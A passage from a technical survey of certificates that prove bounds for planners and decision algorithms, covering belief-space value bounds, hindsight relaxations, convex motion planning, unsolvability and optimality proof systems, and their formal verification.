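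Kohlen and colleagues compare checking a solver's answers with verifying the solver itself. A checker has to read the entire process, which limits its speed, and it needs proof that the solver removed the loops that make bounds ambiguous. But it lets developers improve an unverified solver freely, while a change to verified code needs a new proof.

### When the planner cannot see the state

In a partially observed problem, the planner cannot see the state directly and receives only observations that depend on it. It can summarise what it knows as a belief, a probability for each state, and update the belief after every observation. The beliefs are the states of a new decision process, but there are infinitely many of them. Research on these problems usually maximises reward instead of minimising cost, so an upper bound on value replaces the lower bound on cost.

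HSVI, which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published in 2004, maintains a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value of every belief. Suppose a prize of 10 lies behind one of two doors. The robot may open one door, which ends the task, or first pay 1 to look and learn where the prize is. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the prize is behind the left door.

The lower bound comes from policies that the program has already found. Opening the left door earns 10p on average, and opening the right one earns 10(1 − p). Each earns 5 at p = ½, so the optimal value there is at least 5. For the upper bound, the program stores values at a few beliefs and interpolates between them. The value is 10 when the robot is certain, so a straight line between p = 0 and p = 1 gives an upper bound of 10 at p = ½. Interpolation gives a valid upper bound because the optimal value function is convex, so the value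 at an uncertain belief is never more than the robot would earn on average if it first learned the answer for free.

HSVI narrows the gap by calculating one step ahead. At p = ½, looking leads to certainty and earns 10 − 1 = 9, so both bounds become 9. In larger problems, it explores forward from the initial belief, trying the actions with the highest upper bound and favouring observations after which the gap is still wide. SARSOP, published by Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee in 2008, concentrates on the beliefs that good policies are likely to reach.

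The stored values can serve as a certificate for the upper bound. A checker tests that, at each stored belief, no action earns more than the stored value, counting its immediate reward and the upper bound at the beliefs it leads to. By convexity, the bound then holds at the infinitely many other beliefs too, provided the stored beliefs include certainty about each state. For the lower bound, the checker evaluates the policies.

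In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold. Some valid upper bounds on this probability therefore have no certificate of any length. If a policy beats the threshold, it does so within some finite number of steps, and a program can find such a policy by trying them all. If every valid upper bound had a finite certificate, the program could search for certificates at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed and decide the question. For classical tasks, complexity theory only suggests that some certificates must be very long.

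With discounting, a program can certify the optimal value to within any error above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, all rewards after the first 100 steps are worth at most 0.95¹⁰⁰ × 20, or about 0.12. A finite calculation over the first 100 steps gives bounds that differ by at most that amount, and more steps narrow them further. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with a fixed, moderate number of steps, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, so short certificates are again unlikely in the worst case.

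### Bounds from planning with hindsight

A certificate with one number per state is too large for a problem such as managing stocks of hundreds of products. In 2010, David Brown, James Smith and Peng Sun developed an alternative that bounds the value from a single starting state. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) describes the method, which gives the planner information about the future that no real policy could have. Extra information cannot raise the best achievable cost, so the best cost with that information is a lower bound on the cost of any real policy.

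Suppose a robot must choose between two roads, one of which is blocked, and each is equally likely to be the blocked one. Taking the blocked road has a cost of 10, and taking the open road has a cost of 0. Any policy that must choose without knowing which road is blocked has an expected cost of 5. A planner that knows which road is blocked can always achieve a cost of 0, so hindsight alone gives a useless lower bound of 0.

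The method therefore adds a penalty for using the information. In this example, the penalty adds 5 to the cost when the robot picks the open road and subtracts 5 when it picks the blocked one. For a policy without foresight, the penalty averages zero, so the expected cost doesn't change. With foresight, both choices cost 5, so the lower bound is 5, which is exact. In general, any penalty that averages at most zero for every policy without foresight gives a valid lower bound. A good penalty for each step is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually follows, using an estimate of V*. The bound is exact if the estimate is exact.

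To compute the bound, a program draws many scenarios, each a full list of random outcomes, finds the lowest-cost plan for each with hindsight, and averages the costs. If the costs from 10,000 scenarios have a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of 0.2, and the true bound lies within about 0.4 of it with 95 per cent confidence. More scenarios narrow this range, but never to zero. The program must solve each scenario optimally or use a lower bound on its cost, because the costs of suboptimal plans could push the average above the true optimum.

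An estimate from sampled scenarios is weaker than the other certificates, which are either valid or not. An overseer checking the estimate should draw new scenarios, because the planner could have kept only the scenarios that made its policy look good.

*Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses each round of bounds to construct better penalties for the next. In principle, the bounds reach the true value after finitely many rounds, though the practical version relies on regression and simulation. If the gap for a policy stays wide, the method can also improve the policy. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested it on inventory management and on executing a large trading order. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) extends hindsight bounds to discounted problems that never end.

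### Motion planning and convex relaxation

A robot arm moves through a continuous space of configurations, each a setting of all its joints. A path's length can serve as its cost. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. As *Implicit Graph Search for Planning on Graphs of Convex Sets* (2024) points out, a single obstacle makes the free space non-convex, so ordinary convex optimisation cannot handle the problem.

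*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) uses a graph of convex sets. Convex regions cover much of the free space, and edges join the regions that overlap. A path is a sequence of regions and a point in each. Once the sequence is fixed, finding the best points is a convex problem, which computers solve efficiently. Choosing the sequence is harder and requires a variable for every edge that is 1 if the path uses the edge and 0 otherwise.

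As with vertex cover, the convex relaxation allows any fraction between 0 and 1. Its minimum is a lower bound on the length of any path within the regions. To get an actual path, a program can treat the fractions as probabilities, sample a few sequences and optimise the points for each.

The quality of the bound depends on the formulation. Suppose the start and the goal are 4 metres apart, and a straight wall halfway between them extends 1.5 metres to each side. The shortest path around either end is 2 × √(2² + 1.5²) = 5 metres. A crude relaxation could send half of the robot around each end but measure only the path of the average position, which goes straight through the wall and gives a bound of 4 metres. The graph of convex sets keeps a separate position for each half, so each half travels 5 metres and the bound is exact. The bound can still be too low when the halves meet again in the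 same region, because only their average position has to match there.

Marcucci and colleagues report that the relaxation is very tight, and that this rounding, which takes little computation, is usually enough to find a globally optimal path. Solving the relaxation still takes a lot of computation on large graphs, and *Accelerating Optimization over Graphs of Convex Sets via Neural Network Approximations* (2026) proposes neural networks to speed up the optimisation. If a network's prediction replaces the solved relaxation, the path can still be checked, but there is no lower bound unless the program also supplies a dual solution.

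These bounds assume that the regions contain no collisions. The programs that generate the regions usually accept one after enough random samples inside it are found to be collision-free, so it can still contain thin slivers of obstacle. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, tested a set of regions for two robot arms with 14 joints in total. Only 3.2 per cent of random samples from the overlaps between regions were in collision, but 18 of the 29 paths from GCS\*, a planner that searches such graphs, drove the arms into the shelves, by as much as 91 millimetres. A planner that looks for the shortest path tends to pass through these slivers because that is often shorter than going around the obstacle.

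The lower bound remains valid despite this error. Excluding the colliding parts of the regions only removes paths, so the shortest remaining path cannot be shorter than the bound. A separate certificate is needed to show that the path is collision-free. Xie and Alanwar measure the clearance φ, the smallest distance between any two bodies that must not touch, and use a constant L that limits how fast φ can fall as the joints move. If the clearance at a configuration is φ, no configuration within a distance φ/L of it is in collision. A chain of overlapping balls with these radii then covers the whole path, including the parts between the tested points. Certifying one path takes about 200 clearance measurements and less than half a second.

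Their planner returned certified paths for 15 of the 29 tasks and no path for the other 14. Other runs found certified paths for 13 of those 14, so failing to return a path does not prove that a task is impossible. In the eight cases where GCS\* returned a valid path, the certified path had the same length to four decimal places.

Xie and Alanwar used the straight-line distance between the start and goal configurations as the lower bound, instead of the convex relaxation. The median gap for the 15 paths was 7.1 per cent. Five were within 2 per cent of the bound, and one matched it exactly. The straight line is often a weaker bound, but it holds for every path, while the relaxation holds only for paths that stay inside the regions.

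The straight-line bound is also easier to check, because it takes only one square root, rounded down. Path lengths involve square roots, so they cannot always be written as exact fractions. A convex solver also stops when its answer is within some tolerance, so the minimum it reports may be slightly too high to be a valid lower bound. A careful checker would need a dual solution and would have to round every step in the safe direction. For the clearance test, the robot's measurements give an L of about 3.4, and Xie and Alanwar use 6, a margin far larger than rounding requires. Their certificate relies on the collision checker's model of the arms and shelves, and an error in that model would affect both the clearance measurements and the proof.

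## The first optimality certificates for planners, 2017 to 2023

Optimality certificates for planners grew out of certificates that a task has no plan. In 2016 the planning community held its first competition for proving tasks unsolvable. No tool could check such an answer, so the organisers discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly called one of the domain's tasks unsolvable. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, then gave planners a way to prove that a task is unsolvable.

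### Sets of states that no action leaves

Their certificate is a set of states with three properties:

- it contains the initial state;
- every action that is applicable in a state of the set leads to another state of the set;
- it contains no goal state.

A set of states certifies that a task is unsolvable if it includes the initial state, includes no goal state, and cannot be left by any action. Every sequence of actions from the initial state then stays inside the set, so membership in the set is an invariant and no goal state is reachable. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states has these three properties.

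A smaller description often exists. Suppose the lift in the toy building can no longer stop at floor 3, which removes the three moves into that floor. Take the set of all states in which "lift at 3", "A served", "B aboard" and "B served" are false. This set contains the initial state but no goal state. Only three of the remaining actions could make one of the four variables true, and none of them can be applied in the set, because "A departs" and "B boards" require the lift to be at floor 3 and "B departs" requires B to be aboard. The planner finds the four variables with the same test that a checker uses for landmarks, which identifies the variables that stay false even if true variables never become false.

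### Formulas that a checker can handle

For large tasks, the planner has to describe the set with a logical formula because a list of states would be too long. To test an action, the checker determines whether applying it in any state that satisfies the formula and the action's preconditions always leads to a state that also satisfies the formula. For arbitrary formulas, this test can be as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use restricted kinds of formula that the checker can test in polynomial time.

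One kind is the binary decision diagram, or BDD. It works like a flowchart that tests variables in a fixed order and ends at "yes" or "no". For "a and (b or c)", the diagram tests a first and ends at "no" if a is false. Otherwise it tests b, and it tests c only if b is false. The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out tests that make no difference, so two formulas with the same meaning have the same diagram under the same variable order. This makes formulas easy to compare. A different order can make the diagram exponentially larger.

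Another kind is the Horn formula, a list of clauses that each contain at most one variable without a "not". A clause such as "not a or not b" means that a and b are never both true. A checker can test whether a Horn formula has a solution by repeatedly following forced consequences, much as in the SAT proofs described earlier.

BDDs and lists of clauses can each be short where the other is long. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) gives the example of a formula that is true when an odd number of its n variables are true. A BDD needs only 2n + 1 nodes for this, but any list of clauses for it has exponential length. Conversely, a Horn formula can compactly list many pairs of variables that cannot both be true, but the BDD for the same formula may be huge.

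The 2017 certificates could not combine a BDD from one heuristic with a Horn formula from another, which caused trouble for planners that use several heuristics. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaced the single set with a proof in steps, each of which can use the kind of formula that suits it. The proof establishes that more and more states are "dead", meaning that no plan passes through them. Its main rule is that a set of states is dead if it contains no goal states and every action leads from it either back into the set or into states already proved dead. Once the initial state is proved dead, the task is known to have no plan.

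On 697 unsolvable tasks, the change raised the number of verified certificates from 125 to 167 for one version of A* and from 163 to 184 for another. Without certificates, these versions settled 211 and 230 tasks, respectively. In one extreme case, the certificate shrank from 19.2 GiB to 60 KiB.

Checking the proofs also exposed a discrepancy between a planner by Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann and its published description. The checker rejected the planner's proofs in two domains because the program used a stronger heuristic than the published one. The program's heuristic also used pairs of variables that can never be true together. The checker accepted the proofs after Eriksson and colleagues added those pairs.

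### Five requirements for an optimality certificate

Mugdan and colleagues extended this work from "no plan exists" to "no cheaper plan exists". They judge a type of certificate by five properties:

- **Soundness:** if the checker accepts a certificate for a lower bound, the bound is valid.
- **Completeness:** every valid lower bound has a certificate.
- **Efficient generation:** producing the certificate slows the planner down by at most a polynomial factor.
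- **Efficient verification:** the checker's running time is polynomial in the size of the certificate.
- **Generality:** many common planning methods can produce the certificate after some modification.

These requirements do not conflict with the evidence that some lower bounds have no short certificate, because "efficient" is relative to the planner's own running time and the certificate's size, and either may be exponential in the size of the task. If a planner explores a billion states, its certificate may have a billion entries. The requirements can conflict with each other, however. Eriksson notes that a very general format may slow a planner down more than a format designed for that planner alone.

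### Turning optimality into unsolvability

Mugdan and colleagues' first method changes the task so that existing unsolvability certificates apply. To prove that every plan costs at least x, a program adds x variables, c₀ to cₓ₋₁, which record the cost so far. It replaces each action with copies, one for each current cost at which taking the action keeps the total below x. Each copy requires the variable for the current cost, deletes it and adds the variable for the new cost. The new task has a plan exactly when the original has a plan that costs less than x.

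For the lift, with x = 7, the new task has seven more variables and six copies of each of the sixteen actions, one for each current cost from 0 to 5. A certificate that this task is unsolvable proves that no plan for the lift has fewer than seven actions.

The new task grows in proportion to x. This causes no problem for the lift, but certifying the "give up" plan, which has cost 2ⁿ, would require 2ⁿ counter variables, even though the task description is short. Dold and colleagues therefore describe the growth as exponential in the size of the task.

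Even when x is small, the planner may take far longer to prove the new task unsolvable than it took to find the plan. Mugdan and colleagues show this with a task in which a plan must use n separate switches, each at cost 1, to turn on n lights that are all off at the start. LM-cut, a heuristic that adds up the costs of landmarks, gives the exact remaining cost in this task, so A* finds an optimal plan after exploring only n states.

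The new task allows only n − 1 uses of a switch. Every combination of lights is reachable except the one with all of them on, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 states. LM-cut recognises a state as hopeless only when a single light is still off, and there are n such states. The planner has to explore all the others:

2ⁿ − 1 − n states.

With 20 lights, A* finds the plan after exploring 20 states, but proving it optimal takes 1,048,555 states. LM-cut fails here because it ignores delete effects. It treats a counter variable as staying true once it becomes true, so every remaining switch seems available at the current cost. Copies of the actions remain available until the counter reaches n − 1.

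The new task has a short certificate, the set of states in which exactly one counter variable is true and the number of lights on is at most the cost that variable records. Each action raises the cost by one and turns on one light, so no action leaves the set. A BDD can count the lights with on the order of n² nodes. The exponential growth comes from the search, which cannot find this simple rule.

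The method has two other weaknesses. The certificate does not cover the program that builds the new task, so the checker would not detect an error in that program. The certificate also records a planner's work on the new task, possibly with a different algorithm, rather than why the original planner stopped where it did. Mugdan and colleagues recommend the method as a fallback because it needs only the optimal cost and a planner that can certify unsolvability.

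### Proving bounds for sets of states

Their other method is a proof system for statements of the form "from every state in S, reaching the goal costs at least x". It keeps the set reasoning of the 2018 system, but replaces its rules about dead states with rules about cost:

- From any set, the goal costs at least 0.
- From the empty set, it costs at least infinity, since there is no state to contradict this.
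- A bound for a set holds for each of its subsets.
- If two sets have bounds, their union has the smaller of the two.
- A bound for the initial state is a lower bound for the task.

The remaining rule, the progression rule, creates new bounds. Suppose a state that is not a goal has two successors. An action of cost 6 leads to one of them, from which the goal costs at least 2. An action of cost 4 leads to the other, from which the goal costs at least 5. Any plan from the original state has to begin with one of these actions, so it costs at least

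min(6 + 2, 4 + 5) = 8.

For a set S without goal states, the rule groups actions by cost. Every action of cost i must lead from S either back into S or into a set Sᵢ with a known bound bᵢ. The bound for S is then the smallest value of i + bᵢ. Actions may lead back into S because any plan that reaches the goal must eventually leave S for good, and its actions from that step on have a total cost of at least this bound. The same reasoning covers zero-cost loops. If every action of cost 0 leads back into S, the proof can use the empty set as S₀, whose infinite bound does not affect the minimum.

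Such a proof amounts to a potential function divided into levels. Given a consistent heuristic, let level i contain all states with an estimate of at least i. By consistency, an action of cost j leads from level i to a state in level i − j. Applying the progression rule upwards from level 1 proves that reaching the goal costs at least i from every state in level i. If the heuristic is the true remaining cost, the top level contains the initial state and its bound is the optimal cost. The system is therefore complete, though writing out these levels for a large task would require first solving it from every state.

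When A* returns a plan of cost C*, it provides a potential that the planner can write down. This potential is the dual solution described earlier, with the value C* − *g* for explored states and *h* for the others. The planner sorts the states it has seen into levels by these values and writes each level as a BDD. The checker confirms that each level contains no goal state and that the actions lead where the progression rule requires. The number of statements to check grows with C* times the highest action cost, so a task with large costs needs a long proof even if the search was short.

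The proof still has to show that *h* is a valid bound for states that A* did not explore. This is trivial in blind search, where *h* is always 0, but any other heuristic needs its own proof.

### The h-max heuristic and its proofs

Mugdan and colleagues worked out such proofs for h-max, which Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner described in 2001. It estimates the cost of making each variable true from a state s, again on the assumption that nothing true becomes false. A variable that is true in s has cost 0. Any other variable v has the cost

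c(v) = min over actions *a* that add v of [cost(*a*) + max over preconditions p of c(p)].

The value of h-max is the highest cost of any goal variable. It never overestimates, because a plan has to achieve every precondition and every goal variable, including the one with the highest cost.

At the start of the lift task, "lift at 0" and the two "waiting" variables have cost 0. The other three lift positions have cost 1, the two "aboard" variables have cost 2, and the two "served" variables have cost 3. So h-max is 3, far below the true cost of 7. It is this low because it counts only one passenger's journey and treats the lift as being on every floor it could have reached.

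These costs also give the levels for the proof.

| Level | Variables that must be false | Proved cost to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | lift at 1, 2 or 3; A or B aboard; A or B served | at least 3 |
| 2 | A or B aboard; A or B served | at least 2 |
| 1 | A or B served | at least 1 |

In level 3 the lift can only move, which leads to level 2. Boarding in level 2 leads to level 1, where a departure may serve a passenger. Each level is a conjunction of negated variables, so its BDD is small.

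However, this proof covers only the initial state, and the costs of the variables depend on the state where the calculation starts. A* therefore needs a separate proof for every state it left unexplored because of that state's h-max value. Each proof is short, but a large search leaves many such states.

### What the experiment found

Mugdan and colleagues built both methods into Fast Downward, a widely used planner, and ran it on 1,827 tasks from past planning competitions. In 1,190 of the tasks, every action costs 1, and the other 637 have varying costs. The planner had 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory to create a certificate. A separate program, Helve, then had four hours to check it. Their version of the counter method handled only tasks where every action costs 1. It took the optimal cost from an earlier run of A* with LM-cut, and used either h-max or merge-and-shrink, a heuristic that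 measures distances in a simplified state space.

| Method | Tasks tried | Solved without certificate | Certificate created | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof system, blind search | 1,827 | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| Proof system, h-max | 1,827 | 793 | 652 | 558 |
| Cost counter, h-max | 1,190 | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| Cost counter, merge-and-shrink | 1,190 | 549 | 339 | 316 |

With the proof system, the planner created certificates for 88.6 per cent of the tasks it could solve with blind search and 82.2 per cent of those it could solve with h-max. The checker verified 97.9 and 85.6 per cent of these certificates, respectively. Creating them made the planner about ten times slower on average. With the cost counter and h-max, the planner was often at least 100 times slower.

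A better heuristic reduces the search but can make the result more work to justify. Without certificates, h-max solves 93 more tasks than blind search, but blind search produces 49 more verified answers. The certificates for blind search need no proofs for individual states, while those for h-max tended to be the largest in the experiment.

Every missing certificate in the table is due to a time or memory limit. The checker rejected no certificates, so the experiment found no case where Fast Downward returned a suboptimal plan. This is good evidence for the tasks concerned, but blind search and h-max are among the simplest ways to run the planner. There were no certificates of this kind yet for more elaborate heuristics, where programming errors are more likely.

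The result also depends on Helve. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026) reports a critical bug in it. When a proof stated that one set of actions was contained in another, Helve compared the second set with itself, and so accepted every such statement. In principle, it could have accepted a faulty planner's proof that a solvable task has no plan. The optimality proofs that Mugdan and colleagues describe rely on other kinds of statement, so the bug does not undermine their results. Nicodemus also points out that the checkers read the task after Fast Downward has translated it from PDDL, so an error in that translation could lead to a correct proof about the wrong task.

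### Heuristics that did not fit

Mugdan and colleagues proved their system sound and complete, but wrote that the other three requirements have no "clear-cut answers", because they depend on the algorithm. Each heuristic needs its own translation into the proof system. H-max was convenient because it calculates forwards from the current state, in the same direction as the progression rule, so its intermediate results already describe the levels of the proof.

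With a pattern database, by contrast, the planner calculates costs before the search starts. It picks a few variables, ignores the rest, and works backwards from the goal to find the cost of reaching it from every state of this reduced task. It stores these costs in a table and only looks them up during the search, so there is no forward calculation to log. According to Dold and colleagues, it is unclear how the 2023 system could certify such a heuristic without exploring the reduced task again for every state evaluated. The system's rules seem to allow one shared proof, in which level i contains all states whose table entry is at least i, but Mugdan and colleagues do not develop one.

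When a planner combines heuristics by taking the highest of their estimates, the proof can use whichever heuristic gave that estimate for each state. Cost partitioning instead divides every action's cost among several heuristics and adds up their estimates. The 2023 rules have no step for adding bounds this way, and Mugdan and colleagues left the problem open. Dold and colleagues designed their 2025 format, which writes proofs as inequalities over 0-1 variables, to cover more of these methods.

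## Certificates that cover many planning methods, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 proof system attaches bounds to sets of states, needs a separate translation for each heuristic, and produces proofs that grow with the cost of the plan. Dold and colleagues designed a more flexible format that handles a state and the cost so far together, so costs can be added and compared using ordinary proof steps.

### An invariant over states and costs

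A lower-bound certificate for a number B describes a property φ of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost spent on the way to it. The certificate also contains proofs of three lemmas:

- Initial state lemma: φ holds for the initial state with cost 0.
- Inductivity lemma: if φ holds for (s, c) and an action of cost k leads from s to s′, then φ holds for (s′, c + k).
- Goal lemma: φ does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

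It follows that no plan costs less than B. Suppose one did. Its actions produce a chain of pairs from the initial state at cost 0 to a goal state at the plan's total cost. The first pair satisfies φ and every action preserves φ, so the last pair satisfies it too. By the goal lemma, the total cost is then at least B, which is a contradiction. Since every cost in this chain is below B, the inductivity lemma only has to cover actions that keep the total below B.

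For example, a commuter wants to get from home to the office. Walking to the station costs 1, the train from there to the office costs 3, and a taxi from home to the office costs 6. The variables are "home", "station" and "office". Walking and taking the train costs 4, so B = 4. A suitable φ has two conditions:

- if "station" is true, then c ≥ 1;
- if "office" is true, then c ≥ 4.

Both conditions hold at the start because neither variable is true. Walking raises the cost to at least 1, as the condition for the station requires. The train leaves from the station, where c ≥ 1, so it arrives with c ≥ 4. The taxi arrives with c ≥ 6. The condition for any other variable that stays true still holds, because costs never fall. The goal lemma is the condition for the office.

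Potentials give such invariants directly. If p is a potential with p(I) ≥ B, then "c + p(s) ≥ B" satisfies all three lemmas, because an action of cost k raises c by k and lowers p by at most k, and p is zero at the goal. The commuter's potential is 4 at home, 3 at the station and 0 at the office. Every valid bound also has at least one invariant, the set of pairs in which c is at least the lowest cost of reaching s, though there may be no short formula for that set.

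### Writing the task as inequalities

The certificate uses the language of VeriPB, the proof checker for inequalities over 0-1 variables. It writes the cost c in binary, with one such variable for each digit. In the commuter example, c = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂.

The format relies on reification, which introduces a new variable that is true exactly when some inequality holds. For example, two inequalities make r equivalent to "c ≥ 4":

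4(1 − r) + c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ ≥ 4
4r + (1 − c₀) + 2(1 − c₁) + 4(1 − c₂) ≥ 4

If r is 1, the first inequality requires c ≥ 4. If r is 0, the second requires 7 − c ≥ 4, so c is at most 3. The planner describes φ with a chain of such definitions, which Dold and colleagues call a pseudo-Boolean circuit. Each definition may use only the state variables, the digits of the cost and variables from earlier definitions, such as r.

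To describe actions, the encoding has a second copy of every variable, marked with a prime, for the state and cost after the action. The variable r_train, for instance, implies six conditions:

- "station" is true;
- office′ is true;
- station′ is false;
- home′ equals "home";
- c′ − c = 3;
- c′ < 4.

One inequality can express all six, because a sum of six 0-1 terms is at least 6 only if every term is 1. Another variable, r_T, is true when at least one action's variable is true. The inductivity lemma then becomes "if φ and r_T hold, then φ′ holds", where φ′ is φ with primed variables.

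For the train, φ gives c ≥ 1, and adding c′ − c ≥ 3 gives c′ ≥ 4. This contradicts c′ < 4, so φ rules out taking the train at a total cost below the bound, which completes the proof for the train. The addition takes one step in this language, while a format restricted to clauses would have to add the binary numbers digit by digit.

Writing costs in binary also keeps the encoding small, even for the "give up" plan, for which the 2023 cost counter needed exponentially many variables. The planner defines comparisons such as "c ≥ 4" only for the numbers its proof uses. The same format can therefore certify that a task has no plan. A solvable task with *n* variables has a plan with fewer than 2ⁿ actions, so proving a lower bound of 2ⁿ times the highest action cost shows that no plan exists (if that cost is at least 1).

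The checker confirms that the inequalities for the initial state, goal and actions match the task, generates its own primed copy of φ, and runs VeriPB on the three proofs. These steps take polynomial time in the size of the task and certificate.

### What A* writes down

When A* takes a state s with cost g from the open list, it writes a definition for the property "the state is exactly s and the cost is at least g". At the end of the search, φ is true for a pair if the pair satisfies one of these properties or one of the properties that the heuristic supplied for the remaining open states.

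For each action that is applicable in an explored state s, the planner also logs why the action preserves φ:

- If A* has explored the successor at the same or a lower cost, the successor's own property covers the new pair.
- If the successor is still open, its *f* is at least B, because A* explores every state with a lower *f* before it stops. The heuristic's property covers the new pair.
- If s is the goal state that ended the search, its cost is already B, so no action from it stays below the bound.

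B is unavailable until the planner finds a plan, so the planner writes placeholders for comparisons with the cost during the search and defines them at the end.

This is the earlier list of explored states and their *g* values, in a form that VeriPB can check. The heuristic must produce the proof that its estimates are admissible.

### How a heuristic proves its estimate

For a state s with the estimate h(s), a heuristic certificate contains a property φₛ and three proofs. The proofs show that φₛ holds for s at any cost of at least B − h(s), that actions preserve φₛ, and that φₛ does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B. The result is in effect a lower-bound certificate that starts from s instead of the initial state.

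Such a certificate exists whenever h(s) is no higher than the true remaining cost. The heuristic does not have to be consistent, because each open state can have its own property. The search only has to reopen states when it finds lower-cost routes to them.

For h-max, φₛ has one condition per variable. Let c(v) be the cost that h-max computes for making v true from s, or h-max(s) if that is lower. The condition is:

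if v is true, then c ≥ B − h-max(s) + c(v).

A final condition, c ≥ B − h-max(s), covers the state in which no variable is true. For the commuter at home, h-max assigns 0 to "home", 1 to "station" and 4 to "office", and the estimate is 4. With these values, the conditions are exactly the φ above. As in 2023, h-max needs a new property and a new inductivity proof for every state it evaluates.

Pattern databases, which did not fit well in 2023, need only one property for the whole search. In the lift task with B = 7, for example, a pattern might keep the lift's position and passenger A's variables but ignore passenger B. The table then stores the lowest cost of serving A from each situation, and φ holds when the cost so far plus the table entry is at least 7.

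| Passenger A | Lift | Table entry | φ holds from cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | not at floor 1 | 4 | 3 |
| waiting | at floor 1 | 3 | 4 |
| aboard | not at floor 3 | 2 | 5 |
| aboard | at floor 3 | 1 | 6 |
| served | anywhere | 0 | 7 |

No action lowers the table entry by more than the action's cost, so every action preserves φ. For example, when A boards, the entry falls from 3 to 2 and the cost rises by 1. A is served in every goal state, so φ requires a cost of at least 7 there. The planner proves both facts once, by going through the table. For each state that A* evaluates, the planner then adds one proof step confirming that the state matches its row.

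The table above leaves out impossible situations, such as the lift being on two floors at once, but the basic certificate lists all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the seven variables. Dold and colleagues also describe a version that lists only the combinations from which the goal is reachable in the reduced task, and covers the rest with one extra definition.

### The cost of the proof log

Dold and colleagues argue that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor. Writing the property for an explored state takes time proportional to the number of variables, as does generating the state. Each applicable action needs a proof, but A* has to generate that action's successor anyway. The size of the final definition of φ is proportional to the number of states generated, and the initial state and goal lemmas each add one short step.

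The argument assumes that generating the heuristic's proofs also takes at most a constant factor more work than computing its estimates. For pattern databases, the planner has to consider every action in every state of the reduced task, which is a constant-factor overhead only if the program that built the table did the same. The version with fewer entries keeps the guarantee when a program builds the table more efficiently.

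The assumption is harder to justify for h-max. For each evaluated state, the proof for an action can take time proportional to the number of variables in the whole task, even if the action involves only three of them. A fast implementation of h-max does much less work per action. The overhead is still polynomial, as Helmert and Schindler describe it, but it may not be constant.

These estimates also cover only writing the log. Checking a VeriPB proof can take far longer, as it did in the experiments on problems with several objectives.

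Dold and colleagues report no experiments, and none of the 2026 follow-up work described below measures how long these certificates take to produce or check. The closest measurements are from 2023 and are for a different format.

It is also still a conjecture that the format suits most planning methods. Dold and colleagues call cost partitioning perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. They expect the format to handle it because their inequalities can add up costs for a single transition, but they leave the construction to future work.

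### A formal proof, written largely by language models

*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) proves the main theorems in Isabelle. The proof shows that the format is sound and that a finished run of A* yields a valid certificate if the heuristic certificates are valid. It also covers the certificates for h-max and for both versions of pattern databases.

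Language models wrote most of the formalization. Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the part up to the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 produced the rest with little interaction. Isabelle checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning, but they do have to confirm that the definitions and theorems match what Dold and colleagues meant. A theorem is vacuously true if its assumptions contradict each other, so the formalization applies each set of assumptions to a small concrete task to rule this out.

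The formal version of the pattern database proof requires only that the table's entries for goal states are 0 and that no action lowers an entry by more than the action's cost. The entries do not have to be exact distances, so a table from a faulty program, or one filled with guesses, gives an equally valid bound if it meets both conditions.

Traytel's formalization leaves out every claim about the length of proofs. Traytel replaced reverse unit propagation, which follows only simple forced consequences, with a more permissive rule that accepts any inequality that follows from the earlier ones for 0-1 values, however hard that is to see. The soundness theorem therefore covers all of the original certificates and more. But the permissive rule can prove each of the three lemmas in a single step, so the theorem about A* shows that the lemmas are true but not that they have proofs of reasonable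 length. The constant-factor argument is still proved only on paper. The formalization handles any finite bound B but does not treat unsolvability separately.

### Planning certificates as hardware certificates

Helmert and Schindler studied what happens if the planner outputs φ without the three proofs. They translated planning tasks into the circuits used in hardware model checking. A circuit has inputs, which can change freely at every step, and latches, which store one bit each. The translation creates one input for each action, one latch for each state variable, and enough latches to store the cost in binary. For the lift with B = 7, this gives 16 inputs and 13 latches. A constraint allows at most one action per step, requires its preconditions to hold, and keeps the cost below B. The bad states are the goal states, so the circuit is safe exactly when no plan costs less than B.

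A hardware certificate requires a second circuit, for which Helmert and Schindler use the original circuit with φ as the invariant. They proved that the result is a valid hardware certificate exactly when φ satisfies the three lemmas. Two of the hardware checker's five tests become trivial because the circuits are otherwise identical, and the other three match the lemmas.

Every lower-bound certificate for planning therefore translates in polynomial time into a simple kind of hardware certificate. The translation discards the proofs, so the hardware checker has to find them again with a SAT solver. Checking takes polynomial time with the proofs but is coNP-complete without them. Certificates without proofs would be much smaller and easier for planners to produce, and SAT solvers performed well on such checks in the hardware competition. Helmert and Schindler leave open whether they would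 perform as well on φ from a planner.

Hardware certificates also allow the second circuit to have extra latches, which the translation from planning never uses. These latches can record information about the path so far, in addition to the current state and cost. Helmert and Schindler ask whether a similar feature would help to certify partial-order reduction, which saves search effort by not trying the same independent actions in every possible order. No one has yet found an efficient way to certify its pruning.

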